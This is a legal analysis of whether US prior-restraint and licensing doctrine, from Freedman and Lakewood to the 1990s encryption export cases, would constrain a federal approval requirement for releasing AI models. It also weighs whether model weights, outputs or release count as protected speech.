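The table sets out the rules as the cases leave them. The column on business licences assumes neutral criteria like Littleton's.

| Safeguard | Direct censorship of content | Business licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit on the official | Yes: a specified brief period in which to approve or go to court | Yes: a specified and reasonable period |
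| Restraint before a court rules | Only to preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period | Status quo maintained while the official decides; no fixed period for the court |
| Prompt court decision | Yes, and the procedure must assure it | Yes, but ordinary court procedure is normally enough |
| Who must go to court | The censor | The applicant, under the lead opinion in the Dallas case |
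| Who must prove the case in court | The censor | Not the licensing authority, under the same opinion |

If release counts as speech, the government would prefer the right-hand column, and O'Connor's point about incentives helps it. A company that has spent billions of dollars on AI will not abandon a new model because a lawsuit is expensive. A federal refusal would also close the whole American market, so the company could not ignore it as a film distributor could ignore losing Baltimore. The government would add that its testers measure a technical ability, as a fire inspector checks a building, and do not judge whether a model's answers are moral or proper.

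The argument about incentives is weaker for a university group or a small company that publishes open weights. It may be weaker even for the largest developers, which may hesitate to sue over one model when they will need the same agency's approval for the next.

The developer would respond that the agency is examining a particular work. The Dallas and Littleton licensing rules concerned who the applicant was and where the shop stood, whereas an AI agency would examine what each new model can produce, as Maryland's Board examined each new film. A standard such as "acceptable risk" also requires far more judgment than checking for unpaid taxes and past convictions. And a refusal would keep the model from the public altogether, whereas the justices were relaxed about Littleton's licences partly because readers could probably buy the same book at another shop.

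The developer's comparison fits better when a rule has an official study a model's outputs and decide whether the public may have the model. O'Connor and the Littleton majority both relied on the fact that the officials in their cases did not judge content, and an agency that studies outputs could not easily claim that. It is harder to say whether a test for dangerous abilities depends on content, and a court that found it does not might not apply Freedman at all. Some AI rules do look like business licensing. The FRONTIER Act's registration clause, for example, requires no information about any model.

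If the full set of safeguards applied, an agency that wanted to stop a release would have to sue the developer and prove its case. What it would have to prove is unclear, because courts have no legal test for when a model is too dangerous to release. Maryland's censors had to show that a film was unprotected expression, which usually meant obscene, and courts already had a test for obscenity.

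## What did Lakewood require, and who can sue under it?

Freedman's safeguards limit how long an official can hold up speech, but he or she can meet every deadline and still refuse a licence for a bad reason. The rule against unbridled discretion addresses that problem, and the leading case on it is the Supreme Court's *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), which began as a dispute over newspaper boxes.

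### The mayor and the newsracks

Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, Ohio, used to forbid all private structures on public property, so it refused to let the *Plain Dealer* newspaper put coin-operated newsracks on its pavements. The paper sued and won. Instead of appealing, the city set up a permit system. The mayor could grant or refuse a one-year permit, but had to give reasons for refusing. A permit holder had to carry $100,000 of liability insurance, have an architectural board approve the newsrack's design, and accept any other terms "deemed necessary and reasonable by the Mayor".

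The *Plain Dealer* never applied for a permit and went back to court with a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written. The city won at trial, lost on appeal, and lost 4–3 in the Supreme Court. Justice Brennan held that the mayor's powers to refuse permits and to add terms were unconstitutional. The majority did not decide whether the insurance and design rules were valid.

The ordinance let the mayor deny a newsrack permit by stating only that it was not in the public interest. He could also grant a permit but require the newsrack to be placed where no reader could reach it. The city asked the Court to presume that he would act only for reasons of health, safety or welfare. Brennan answered that courts may not presume an official's good faith when the official licenses speech. The limits on the official's discretion must appear in the law's text, in a binding interpretation by a court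 or agency, or in a well-established practice. Requiring the mayor to give reasons was not enough, because the ordinance did not restrict which reasons counted. Court review was not enough either, even if it was fast, because judges would still need a standard to apply.

### Suing without applying

In most trades, someone who objects to a licensing law must apply for a license and wait for the decision before challenging the law. In 1905 the Court upheld a New York man's conviction for selling milk without a permit. A board had wide discretion over permits, but nobody had shown that it had abused its power in his case. Brennan gave two reasons for treating speech differently.

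The first is self-censorship. A newspaper that wants a permit may endorse the mayor or drop a critical story without being asked. A court cannot correct this by reviewing the mayor's decisions one at a time, because the mayor has taken no action for it to review.

Brennan's other reason was that bias is hard to prove. If the law contains no standards, an official who refuses a hostile newspaper can find a respectable reason afterwards and a different one for the next applicant. A judge will struggle to tell an honest refusal from a biased one. A small, unpopular paper may be unable to afford a lawsuit, and its news will be out of date by the time it wins.

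Anyone subject to such a law can therefore challenge it without first applying for a licence. The FRONTIER Act would leave some room for this kind of challenge, because it makes an exception for constitutional claims against its emergency section. A developer would still have to persuade a court that a power to stop releases is enough like a licence for Lakewood to apply.

### The nexus requirement and the building permit

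Officials have discretion over many things that a newspaper needs, and Brennan did not want to let publishers challenge every law granting such discretion on its face. He required the law to have a close enough "nexus to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with expression," to create a real and substantial threat of the two harms. The newsrack ordinance had two features that together met this requirement.

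One feature of the Lakewood ordinance was its annual permit. The mayor decided without seeing the next year's newspapers, but he could guess their content from what the paper had already printed. The publisher knew this, and so was under pressure not to displease him. Repeated applications for new AI models would put similar pressure on developers.

The ordinance also dealt specifically with newspaper circulation. Brennan thought an official whose particular job is to review expression will develop an expertise that favours censorship. An agency that approved only AI models would have a similarly narrow job.

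Brennan contrasted this with a law requiring building permits. A city could misuse such a law against an unpopular newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but the chance would seldom arise. If it did, a judge could compare the newspaper's treatment with that of other builders, so the newspaper would have to wait to sue until it could allege actual misuse. Brennan took the same view of permits for soft-drink machines, since a vendor who loses a machine can still say whatever he likes.

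### White's dissent

Justice White, joined by Justices Stevens and O'Connor, thought the mayor was not licensing any protected activity. In his view, the First Amendment protects selling newspapers in the street but does not entitle a publisher to occupy part of the pavement with a metal box for months or years, any more than it entitles a bookseller to put a shop there. He believed a city could ban newsracks from its pavements altogether, a question the majority left open. He read the earlier cases as allowing a speaker to challenge a licensing law without first applying for a permit, but only if the law covered something the government could not ban outright, such as leafleting or showing films. Because he thought newsracks fell outside that rule, he would have required the *Plain Dealer* to apply first and complain only if the mayor treated it unfairly.

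The facts gave him some support. Everyone in Lakewood lived within a quarter of a mile of a shop or box that sold papers around the clock, and the trial judge had found that the mayor was ready to grant permits. The paper had not applied under the challenged ordinance, or under an interim one without the alleged defects that was in force for 18 months. The paper's lawyer agreed when a justice suggested that his client would rather win the lawsuit than put out the boxes.

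White also thought the nexus test was vague and easy to evade. Another Lakewood ordinance gave the city council unlimited discretion over all other structures on public property. If the city repealed its newsrack rules and applied that ordinance to newsracks too, the majority's test would apparently allow it, although the city would then have even fewer standards for them. Brennan's answer about comparing applicants works poorly here, because a council with unlimited discretion may have treated everyone inconsistently. Congress could try to evade the test the same way by putting AI models under a broad approval law for dangerous technology, but it would then have to require approval in many other industries.

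The majority answered White's main argument by saying that a ban and a discretionary licence do different kinds of harm. It relied on a 1948 case that struck down a rule letting a police chief decide who could use vans fitted with loudspeakers, and a 1949 case that allowed a city to ban them. A licence with no standards lets the mayor favour his friends over his critics, while a ban silences both. The majority seems right, because White's approach would let the mayor keep that power until somebody could prove he had abused it.

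White's dissent may not help the government defend an AI approval requirement. He said he would apply the strict rule to a law licensing all newspaper distribution, or every shop that sold newspapers. If releasing a model is protected speech, a law that covers every method of release looks much like those examples. The government could more easily use his argument to defend a law that licensed only the publication of weights and left API access unlicensed, because that law would regulate one method of distribution. But his argument depended heavily on the city's ownership of the pavement, and developers mostly use private computers.

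### Parade permits and fees

The test for how definite a standard must be comes from Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham (1969). On Good Friday 1963, three Black ministers, including Fred Shuttlesworth, led 52 people on a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama. They walked two abreast on the pavement and obeyed the traffic signals, but the police arrested them for parading without a permit. The city commission could refuse a permit whenever it thought that "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed Shuttlesworth's conviction, holding that a law requiring a licence for speech must contain "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

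In 1967 Alabama's highest court tried to save the ordinance by interpreting it as an even-handed traffic rule. Justice Stewart called this "a remarkable job of plastic surgery", but it came four years too late for Shuttlesworth. In 1963 officials had applied the ordinance as written. When Shuttlesworth's representative asked for a permit, Commissioner Connor told her that he would "picket" her over to the city jail. The Court had upheld a New Hampshire parade law in 1941, although its text gave no criteria, because the state's courts had interpreted it narrowly and nothing showed that officials had applied it more broadly.

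As the Constitutional Law Reporter notes, the Court also confirmed that someone faced with an invalid licensing law may ignore it and speak. Few AI developers would want to rely on this, because they would face penalties if a court later found the standards definite enough.

Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement (1992) applied the same rule to fees. The Georgia county charged up to $1,000 for a permit to demonstrate, and its administrator could adjust the amount to cover the costs of paperwork and public order. In 1989 the Nationalist Movement wanted to rally against the federal holiday for Martin Luther King Jr., and the administrator charged it $100 for ten hours of his time. The group sued instead of paying.

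The administrator testified that he set fees by his own idea of what was reasonable. He had deliberately undercounted the cost of his time and left out clerical work. He had once charged the organisers of a bicycle race $25, and the county's lawyer said the Girl Scouts had paid $5. The U.S. Supreme Court held the ordinance invalid on its face by five votes to four. The trial judge had found that the $100 fee reflected only neutral costs, but the majority thought this irrelevant, because a facial challenge to an official's discretion does not depend on the facts of one permit. The $1,000 cap made no difference either. The majority also objected that the fee could include the cost of policing hostile crowds and so would depend on what the speaker said.

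Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought that four different fees hardly proved unlimited discretion, and he wanted the lower courts to find out how the county actually set them. Lakewood allows a settled practice to make up for a vague law, but under the majority's approach, inconsistent decisions in a new agency's first few cases can become evidence against that law.

### Four possible standards for AI models

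Suppose two companies submit models that score the same on a test of whether they can help someone grow a pathogen. The agency approves one and refuses the other, whose chief executive has been criticising the President. The second company suspects retaliation. The statute's wording largely determines whether a judge could find out if that suspicion is correct.

**"Such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate"** is even looser than the wording in Lakewood, which required the mayor to think his terms necessary and reasonable. The test here is the Secretary's own opinion. The Secretary could approve both models but require the critic's company to wait a year, and a judge would have no standard for reviewing that condition. A court would very probably strike the phrase down unless another clause listed the conditions the Secretary could impose.

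"Unreasonable risk" does not specify the type of harm, how likely it must be or which benefits can outweigh it. The government could cite negligence cases, where courts often use the idea, but juries in those cases look back at a known accident, whereas the agency would be predicting one. If the agency replied that the critic's model had more users and weaker safeguards, the judge could not rule those reasons out. Birmingham's "safety" and "public welfare" standards had the same defect. "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" is better because it names the harm, but it still leaves the agency to decide how much risk is too much. The early RAISE Act used that standard but did not require approval, so Lakewood probably would not have applied to it.

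**"Catastrophic risk."** Without a definition, this standard is little better. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes terms a judge can check, such as a casualty threshold and an exception for information already available. An agency could not openly refuse a model because of its political answers. But the definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" without setting a probability, so an official could call one company's risk material and another's immaterial on identical test results. The agency could largely fix this with a binding regulation on which results show a material risk, since Lakewood accepts limits of that kind. Guidance that the agency could ignore would not be enough.

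Suppose the statute sets a numerical score on a named test, so that the agency must approve any model that scores below 20% on a specified version of the pathogen test. The judge could see that both models passed and order the second approval. This standard is the easiest to review, provided that the agency cannot regain its discretion, for example by changing the test after receiving a model, trying harder to draw dangerous answers out of one company's model, or waiving the limit for companies it likes. Forsyth County's administrator also had a formula on paper, but he decided which costs to count. The statute would therefore need to fix the testing procedure as well as the score. The federal reviews of 2026 also raise the problem of secrecy, since a company that cannot see the test cannot easily show that the agency misapplied it.

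A definite score can still be a bad measure of danger, and a test written into a statute may soon be out of date. Those weaknesses affect whether the law serves its purpose well enough, but they do not give the official unbridled discretion.

### Does Moody change the rule?

In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court made facial challenges harder in general. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, had challenged Florida and Texas laws on how social media platforms moderate posts. Sieff, Kumar and Gossett (2024), in *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms*, explain that the justices confirmed the platforms' right to select and arrange posts, but sent both cases back because the lower courts had not analyzed the facial challenges properly.

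Under that framework, a court must first determine the law's full scope, including which activities and companies it covers. It must then decide which applications are unconstitutional, and it can hold the law facially invalid only if those substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

NetChoice has since lost several appeals. The Fifth Circuit (2025) set aside an injunction against a Mississippi law on minors' use of online platforms because the trial judge had not analysed the facts closely enough. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Ninth Circuit Applies Moody to Bar Facial Constitutional Challenges to California Law* (2026), describes a similar defeat. The Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's requirement that children under 16 have parental consent to use social media, according to internetcases' *Ohio children's social media law upheld on appeal*. AP's *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use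 of social media restored* reports that the panel was divided.

None of these laws required platforms to get an official's permission to operate, so the rulings do not settle whether Lakewood survives, but it probably does. Under Moody, courts must separate a law's constitutional applications from its unconstitutional ones, but a licensing law with no standards gives officials unlimited power over every applicant, including those who eventually get a licence. The justices made much the same point in Forsyth County when they disregarded the trial judge's finding about the $100 fee.

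The government's best reply would be that Forsyth County itself discussed facial challenges as a matter of overbreadth, meaning that a law reaches too much protected speech, and that Moody governs overbreadth claims. This reply would be stronger if the statute covered many systems that have little to do with speech, such as software that controls machinery. A developer might then have to show how much of the law's reach concerned expression, which overlaps with the nexus requirement.

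A developer may not need a facial challenge. In *LIA Network v. City of Kerrville, Texas*, Judge Davis (2025) considered an ordinance that required a permit for door-to-door solicitation, among other restrictions. The city had not fined the campaigners who sued, but it would not promise not to enforce the ordinance against them. The Fifth Circuit let them challenge the ordinance as it would apply to their own plans. The city argued that the trial judge had misapplied Moody, but Davis found the argument misplaced because the Fifth Circuit considers as-applied claims first and never reached the facial challenge.

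An injunction won that way protects only the person who sued. A developer can readily use this method to argue that a rule would forbid its next release. But if it objects that an official has too much power, and the official has not yet used that power, a court has little to examine about the developer's own case. Lakewood allowed facial challenges partly for that reason.

The Tenth Circuit was still using Lakewood's test two years after Moody, in *Utah Political Watch, Inc. v. Musselman* (Tymkovich, 2026). Bryan Schott, a journalist who had covered Utah's legislature for more than 25 years, left a newspaper and started his own news site. The legislature then refused him a press credential under a policy that excluded blogs and independent media and let officials refuse credentials "for any reason". Even so, the court rejected his facial claim of prior restraint, because the policy controlled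 access to parts of the Capitol and Schott could publish whatever he liked without a credential. The court revived his separate claims of viewpoint discrimination.

Tymkovich also called the policy a law of general application because it covered all journalists who wanted credentials. This stretches Brennan's idea, since a building code applies to everybody and a rule for journalists is closer to a rule for newspapers. The opinion followed an earlier Tenth Circuit ruling that a law permits decisions based on expression only if its text expressly does so. An agency whose statute covered only dangerous capabilities could rely on that reading in the Tenth Circuit. But the opinion also confirms that restrictions on "speaking or distributing a message" remain open to facial challenge, so the agency would first have to show that releasing a model is neither.

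## Is releasing a model speech, or conduct closely tied to speech?

The licensing cases help a developer only if a testing mandate restricts speech or something closely tied to it. A developer could make that claim about the model's weights, its outputs (the text, images and code it produces), or the act of offering it to the public. A court could protect one of these and not the others. Lawyers who disagree about whether AI is speech are often talking about different ones.

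### The weights

The main argument against protecting model weights as speech is that they mostly tell a machine what to do, and people do not use them to communicate. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, accepts that source code can be speech, as several courts held in cases about encryption software, because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to one another. Nobody reads weights that way. A typical model has billions of them, and even a skilled engineer who opened the file would learn almost nothing without running the model or analysing it with other software.

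Rozenshtein rejects the argument a developer might make that a file of weights is speech because it conveys how the model works. Borrowing from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, he reasons that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but the padlock is still not speech, since every object conveys information about itself in that sense. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Securing the Weights* and call spreading weights conduct. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable operational assets that someone might steal or misuse.

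Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, and a court would then apply the O'Brien test. A limit on sharing weights could also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. But most people use models that run on a company's servers, so they don't need the weights.

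In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that a model's weights are data, while its algorithms are instructions, which he would leave to the O'Brien test. The weights of a language model encode an enormous collection of human writing, and people make many judgments about what to include. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. The Supreme Court confirmed in Moody that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, and Paradis sees no principled reason why encoding the compilation should end the protection. He does not think it matters that people can't read weights, since they can't read the etchings on a CD either. He limits the argument to language models, excluding models trained on protein folding or Go.

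The CD is a poor comparison because a CD player reproduces a recording that the publisher chose, while a model produces sentences that nobody chose and that may appear nowhere in its training data. Paradis concedes that weights abstract their sources far more than ordinary compression does, but replies that this makes no difference under current doctrine. His point about curation is better, especially for a model that a developer deliberately built around a viewpoint, though it is less convincing for a model trained on as much text as the company could collect.

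Rozenshtein probably has the stronger case on weights. Better research tools may one day make weights readable, which would weaken part of his argument, but people would still share them mainly so others can run the model.

### The outputs

A model's outputs look like speech, so the dispute is about whose speech they are. Salib argues in a law review article that they are nobody's. The model has no constitutional rights. The outputs are not the developer's speech, because the developer builds the model to produce almost any text, including opinions that everyone at the company would reject. Salib compares the developer to a parent, who does not speak through a child. The company cannot claim the outputs as a corporation either, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. The outputs are also not the user's speech, because the user asks a question to get something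 new.

Salib would still limit how the government can regulate outputs, because people with rights read them and use them to compose their own speech. He would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict a tool for making speech, but would require no more than a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest for laws that restrict only what people can listen to. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further in *Intentionally Unintentional*, arguing that because a model has no intentions, its outputs are not speech, and its users have little or no right to receive them.

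*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, starts with the reader's rights instead of the speaker's. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the addressee's rights to strike down a law that let the Post Office withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card requesting it. In Smith v. California (1959), the Court struck down a city ordinance that made booksellers liable for any obscene book on their shelves, even if they did not know what was in it, because a bookseller afraid of liability would stock fewer books and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold thinks pressure on an AI company would restrict its users' reading in the same way.

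He also relies on editorial control. An AI company chooses a model's training data, trains it to behave in certain ways and limits what it will discuss. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Asian Vikings and a multicultural set of Founding Fathers. Critics blamed Google for the opinions the pictures seemed to express, and Google changed the system.

The argument from readers' rights is stronger because it does not depend on finding a human speaker. Salib's most lenient test also looks doubtful here. Its wording resembles that of Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), in which the Court let the government keep a Belgian Marxist out of the country although American academics wanted to hear him. The Court deferred to the government because the case concerned immigration, and that reason does not apply to a law about what American companies offer American customers.

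But people wrote the material in all of Barthold's cases. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, considers it an open question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read what an AI writes. He would still apply the usual ban on viewpoint discrimination to AI, and he points out that unprotected speech, such as criminal solicitation, stays unprotected when a machine produces it.

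The editorial control argument is less useful against a narrow safety rule, such as one meant to stop models from helping people build illegal weapons. AI companies already try to prevent this. A company could object that the choice should be its own, but it would struggle to say what message the rule forces it to change.

### The act of release

A distributor can claim First Amendment protection for someone else's work, as Smith did for books he sold and Freedman did for a film he showed. A developer could therefore argue that it offers the public a tool for reading and writing, and that it doesn't matter who, if anyone, wrote each sentence. xAI has gone further in its suit against Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that developing a model is itself an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

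The opposing view is that a safety law regulates what a model can do. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield, takes this view in defending SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill gave developers of frontier models a choice between certifying that they had reasonably excluded certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people, and taking precautions against misuse. A developer probably couldn't take those precautions after publishing a model's weights, so the bill would have prevented some open releases.

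The three still thought it constitutional. They see general AI systems as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than speech itself, usually intermediate scrutiny. They compare a rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market to a burn ban. A state with a wildfire problem can forbid all fires in a dry year, even though the ban temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

The comparison fits some dangers better than others. Fire is dangerous even if nobody sees it, and so is a model that breaks into computer systems by itself. But a model that explains how to grow a pathogen is dangerous because somebody reads the explanation.

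A burn ban also applies to everyone, whereas under an approval requirement an official decides who may proceed. If the fire chief could choose which groups might burn an effigy, the rule would raise a Lakewood problem, however dry the forest was. The Lawfare article concedes that California could not reject every developer's certification unread or deliberately set standards that nobody could meet. It does not discuss an official who approves some applicants and refuses others.

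### What have courts ruled?

The best-known ruling is Garcia v. Character Technologies, from a federal trial court in Florida. A teenage boy killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and his mother sued the company behind it for wrongful death and for selling a defective product, among other claims. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. It compared its chatbots to video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

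On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. But she held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the output.

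Judge Conway's ruling is weaker authority than its reputation suggests. She left the question open at an early stage, and the case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. She was also considering damages after a death, a remedy that courts applying prior restraint doctrine prefer to restrictions imposed before speech occurs. The part of the ruling about users may help developers more than the rest helps regulators, because it would let a company challenge a licensing law on its customers' behalf.

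Conway drew partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in Moody, in which she asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves it to a language model to decide which posts are hateful. Barthold calls a test of human choice unworkable because Jackson Pollock's paintings are protected even though he did not know where each drop of paint would land. This example answers an argument about unpredictability, but not Salib's argument that a developer has no particular message to convey.

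Hurley (1995) is a better response to Salib. In that case, the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston even though the parade combined many voices and had no single message. The Cato Institute (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI tools. The comparison is imperfect because parade organisers can see who is marching, while a developer learns what its model will write only when someone prompts it.

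A 2026 case involves a law that is closer to a rule about what a model may do. Minnesota forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that add nudity to a photograph of an identifiable person, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July, calling the law a ban on speech and on "the tools of visual expression", according to CBS News. The state replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that legislatures may stop the tools that make such images.

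Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 4 September, finding that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). A court normally grants such an order only if the appeal has some prospect of success, but this one doesn't show whether the judges thought the images were speech, the tool was protected or the statute was too broad.

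xAI's other suits had produced no clear answer by the spring of 2026. Colorado agreed not to enforce its discrimination law until a court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, so the pause there was not a ruling on speech. In California, xAI failed to get an injunction against a law requiring disclosures about training data, and it appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

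Two other rulings from the summer of 2026 bear on the theories above but don't decide between them. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July Google failed to win dismissal of a defamation suit over false statements by its AI. If a company can be liable for what its model says about someone, the outputs look more like someone's speech, though a court could instead treat a false statement as a product defect.

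According to a critical article in Techdirt, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a federal court in San Jose, California, ruled in August on online platforms and treated their decisions to block content, but not their recommendations, as protected. Under that approach, a model's refusals might count as its developer's editorial choices, while its ordinary answers might not.

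### Is a model more like a newsrack or a computer?

A developer can win under Lakewood even if a court finds that model weights are not speech. Lakewood requires a licensing law to have a close nexus to expression or to conduct commonly associated with expression. The permit law for newsracks met this requirement, although a newsrack is not itself speech. A building code does not meet it, even when applied to a newspaper's building.

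Whether a law meets Lakewood's nexus requirement depends on what the law singles out and how an official could use the power it grants. The requirement may therefore matter more to a testing mandate than whether model weights are speech.

Lakewood also limits what the government gains by calling a model a tool. Even if courts apply only intermediate scrutiny to regulations of tools, Lakewood's rule against unbridled licensing discretion still applies, as it did to newsracks, which are tools for distributing newspapers.

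The developer would say that people use language models much as they use newspapers and presses. They ask the models questions and use them to write, edit, and translate what others have written. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of American adults, and 74% of those under 30, said they used AI to find information. A printing press is also a machine, and England required licences for presses because of what people might print on them.

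The reviewing agency would also know more about what it was licensing than Lakewood's mayor, who could only guess at what a newspaper's future issues would contain. Officials with access to a finished model could question it about the President and read its answers. A developer who expected this might tone down the model's political answers before submitting it, and no court would learn of the change.

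Governments have already shown an interest in those answers. In July 2025, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to use only language models that are neutral and free of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order covers only the government's own use of AI, so it may well be lawful, but it shows what an official with wider powers might look for. China reviews models before the public can use them. Paradis, citing the *Financial Times*, describes audits there that examine the training data and the model's responses. Chinese developers prepare by removing problematic material and compiling lists of sensitive keywords such as "Winnie the Pooh".

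The government would compare a frontier model to a computer. The same model can draft a sermon, find a fault in a program, design a protein or operate other software, and much of this has nothing to do with expressing ideas. People write on laptops and speak on telephones, but a safety standard for the batteries does not license speech. The American bills define the models they cover by the computing power used in training, without mentioning opinions or even text. An agency that tested whether models could help with weapons would need biologists and security engineers, who would not develop the censor's expertise that worried Brennan.

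That argument has some force, especially as models do more work without producing anything for a person to read. It would be stronger if the approval law covered many kinds of machine, because a judge could then compare applicants, as with building permits. An AI agency would have only a few applicants, and nearly all would submit models that write. The FRONTIER Act's definition would not help, because it covers general-purpose models, which include chatbots but not a specialised protein model.

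Even expert testers would have to prompt the model and judge its answers, so their expertise is only partly reassuring. An agency that measured only whether a model could break into a test network would have less reason to read the model's output on other subjects.

A law that required approval for every release of a frontier language model would probably meet the nexus requirement, although no court has yet applied Lakewood to AI. Even Atkinson and colleagues, who deny that outputs are speech, say that requiring a licence to release a model may trigger the prior restraint doctrine if courts disagree.

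### Publishing weights and hosting a model

A company that hosts a model sends each answer to its users. It can add instructions to their requests, filter the replies and change its policy at any time. This resembles a publisher's continuing control over a newspaper, so the argument from editorial control is strongest for hosted models. The argument from readers' rights is also simple, because blocking the service directly stops users from reading what they want to read.

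A developer that publishes weights gives up control over what the model says, and some users retrain the model to say things the developer would hate. The developer can hardly claim the retrained model's outputs as its own speech. It could rely on Paradis's argument that the weights are a compilation, or on the rights of the people who will use them. Rozenshtein would answer the second argument by saying that those people can use a hosted model instead.

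If the public can still use a model through its developer's servers, a limit on publishing the weights restricts less speech and is easier to justify under O'Brien. This argument is weaker under Lakewood. The people of Lakewood could also buy the *Plain Dealer* in nearby shops, but Brennan did not think this made the mayor's discretion acceptable.

Hosted access is an imperfect substitute for having the weights, because the host can refuse a request, watch what its customers ask or withdraw the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without anybody's permission. In that respect, publishing weights is more like giving away printing presses than selling newspapers. The developer has a weaker claim to be speaking than a newspaper publisher does, but publishing the weights is still closely tied to other people's speech.

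Congress could make an approval requirement easier to defend by limiting it to published weights, because hosted models have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers both, so if a court read it as requiring approval, a challenger could focus on hosted models.

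## How have courts treated licensing of software and other technical products?

The closest precedents for a model approval requirement come from the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to send encryption software abroad. Officials feared what strangers would do with a program that anyone could copy. In 1996 two federal judges ruled on the same State Department rule within nine months of each other, and one upheld it while the other struck it down. The government used export controls again in its June 2026 order on AI.

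### One export rule, two judges

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department kept such software on the same list of controlled arms as tanks and body armour. Exporting a listed program required a licence, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. The government worried that encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications.

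In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code (the program text that programmers write) of several encryption programs. The department said the book was exempt. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article".

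In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He assumed that the First Amendment protected the code, but held that the right test depends on the government's reason for a rule. The government wanted to keep the code away from foreign intelligence targets and did not object to the ideas in it, so Richey called the rule content-neutral and applied the *O'Brien* test. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same code from the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he declined to review.

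Judge Richey did not examine how the State Department decided on licences for software. Karn argued prior restraint only against a related rule on technical data, and Richey held that Karn could not challenge that rule because the department had not applied it to him. The decision is therefore weak authority on whether Freedman and Lakewood apply to software.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing process itself. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence for Snuffle, an encryption program, and for an academic paper describing it. The department said the program needed one, and in 1993 said the same of the paper. It reversed its decision on the paper in 1995, after Bernstein had sued.

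In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein. She had already held that source code is speech. She now rejected the government's argument that a content-neutral rule could not be a prior restraint. She reasoned that a licensing scheme without safeguards is invalid, whatever the law's purpose, because it gives an official the power to discriminate or delay. The arms export rules set no deadline, gave officials no criteria for approval and provided no review by a court.

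Patel also required the third Freedman safeguard, the government's duty to go to court and prove its case, which had split the justices in the Dallas case. She thought encryption licensing was closer to film censorship, because the rule singled out one subject and required a licence for each item. An applicant who was denied a licence for one program might not think a lawsuit worthwhile. A requirement to get approval for AI models would also apply to each model separately.

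Richey asked why the government wanted to control the software, while Patel asked how much power the licensing official had. Patel's approach follows Lakewood more faithfully for a law closely tied to expression, because a legitimate purpose does not limit what an official may do with a vague standard. The parties' arguments also mattered, since Karn mostly argued that his diskette was pure speech and deserved strict scrutiny, which steered Richey towards choosing between strict scrutiny and O'Brien.

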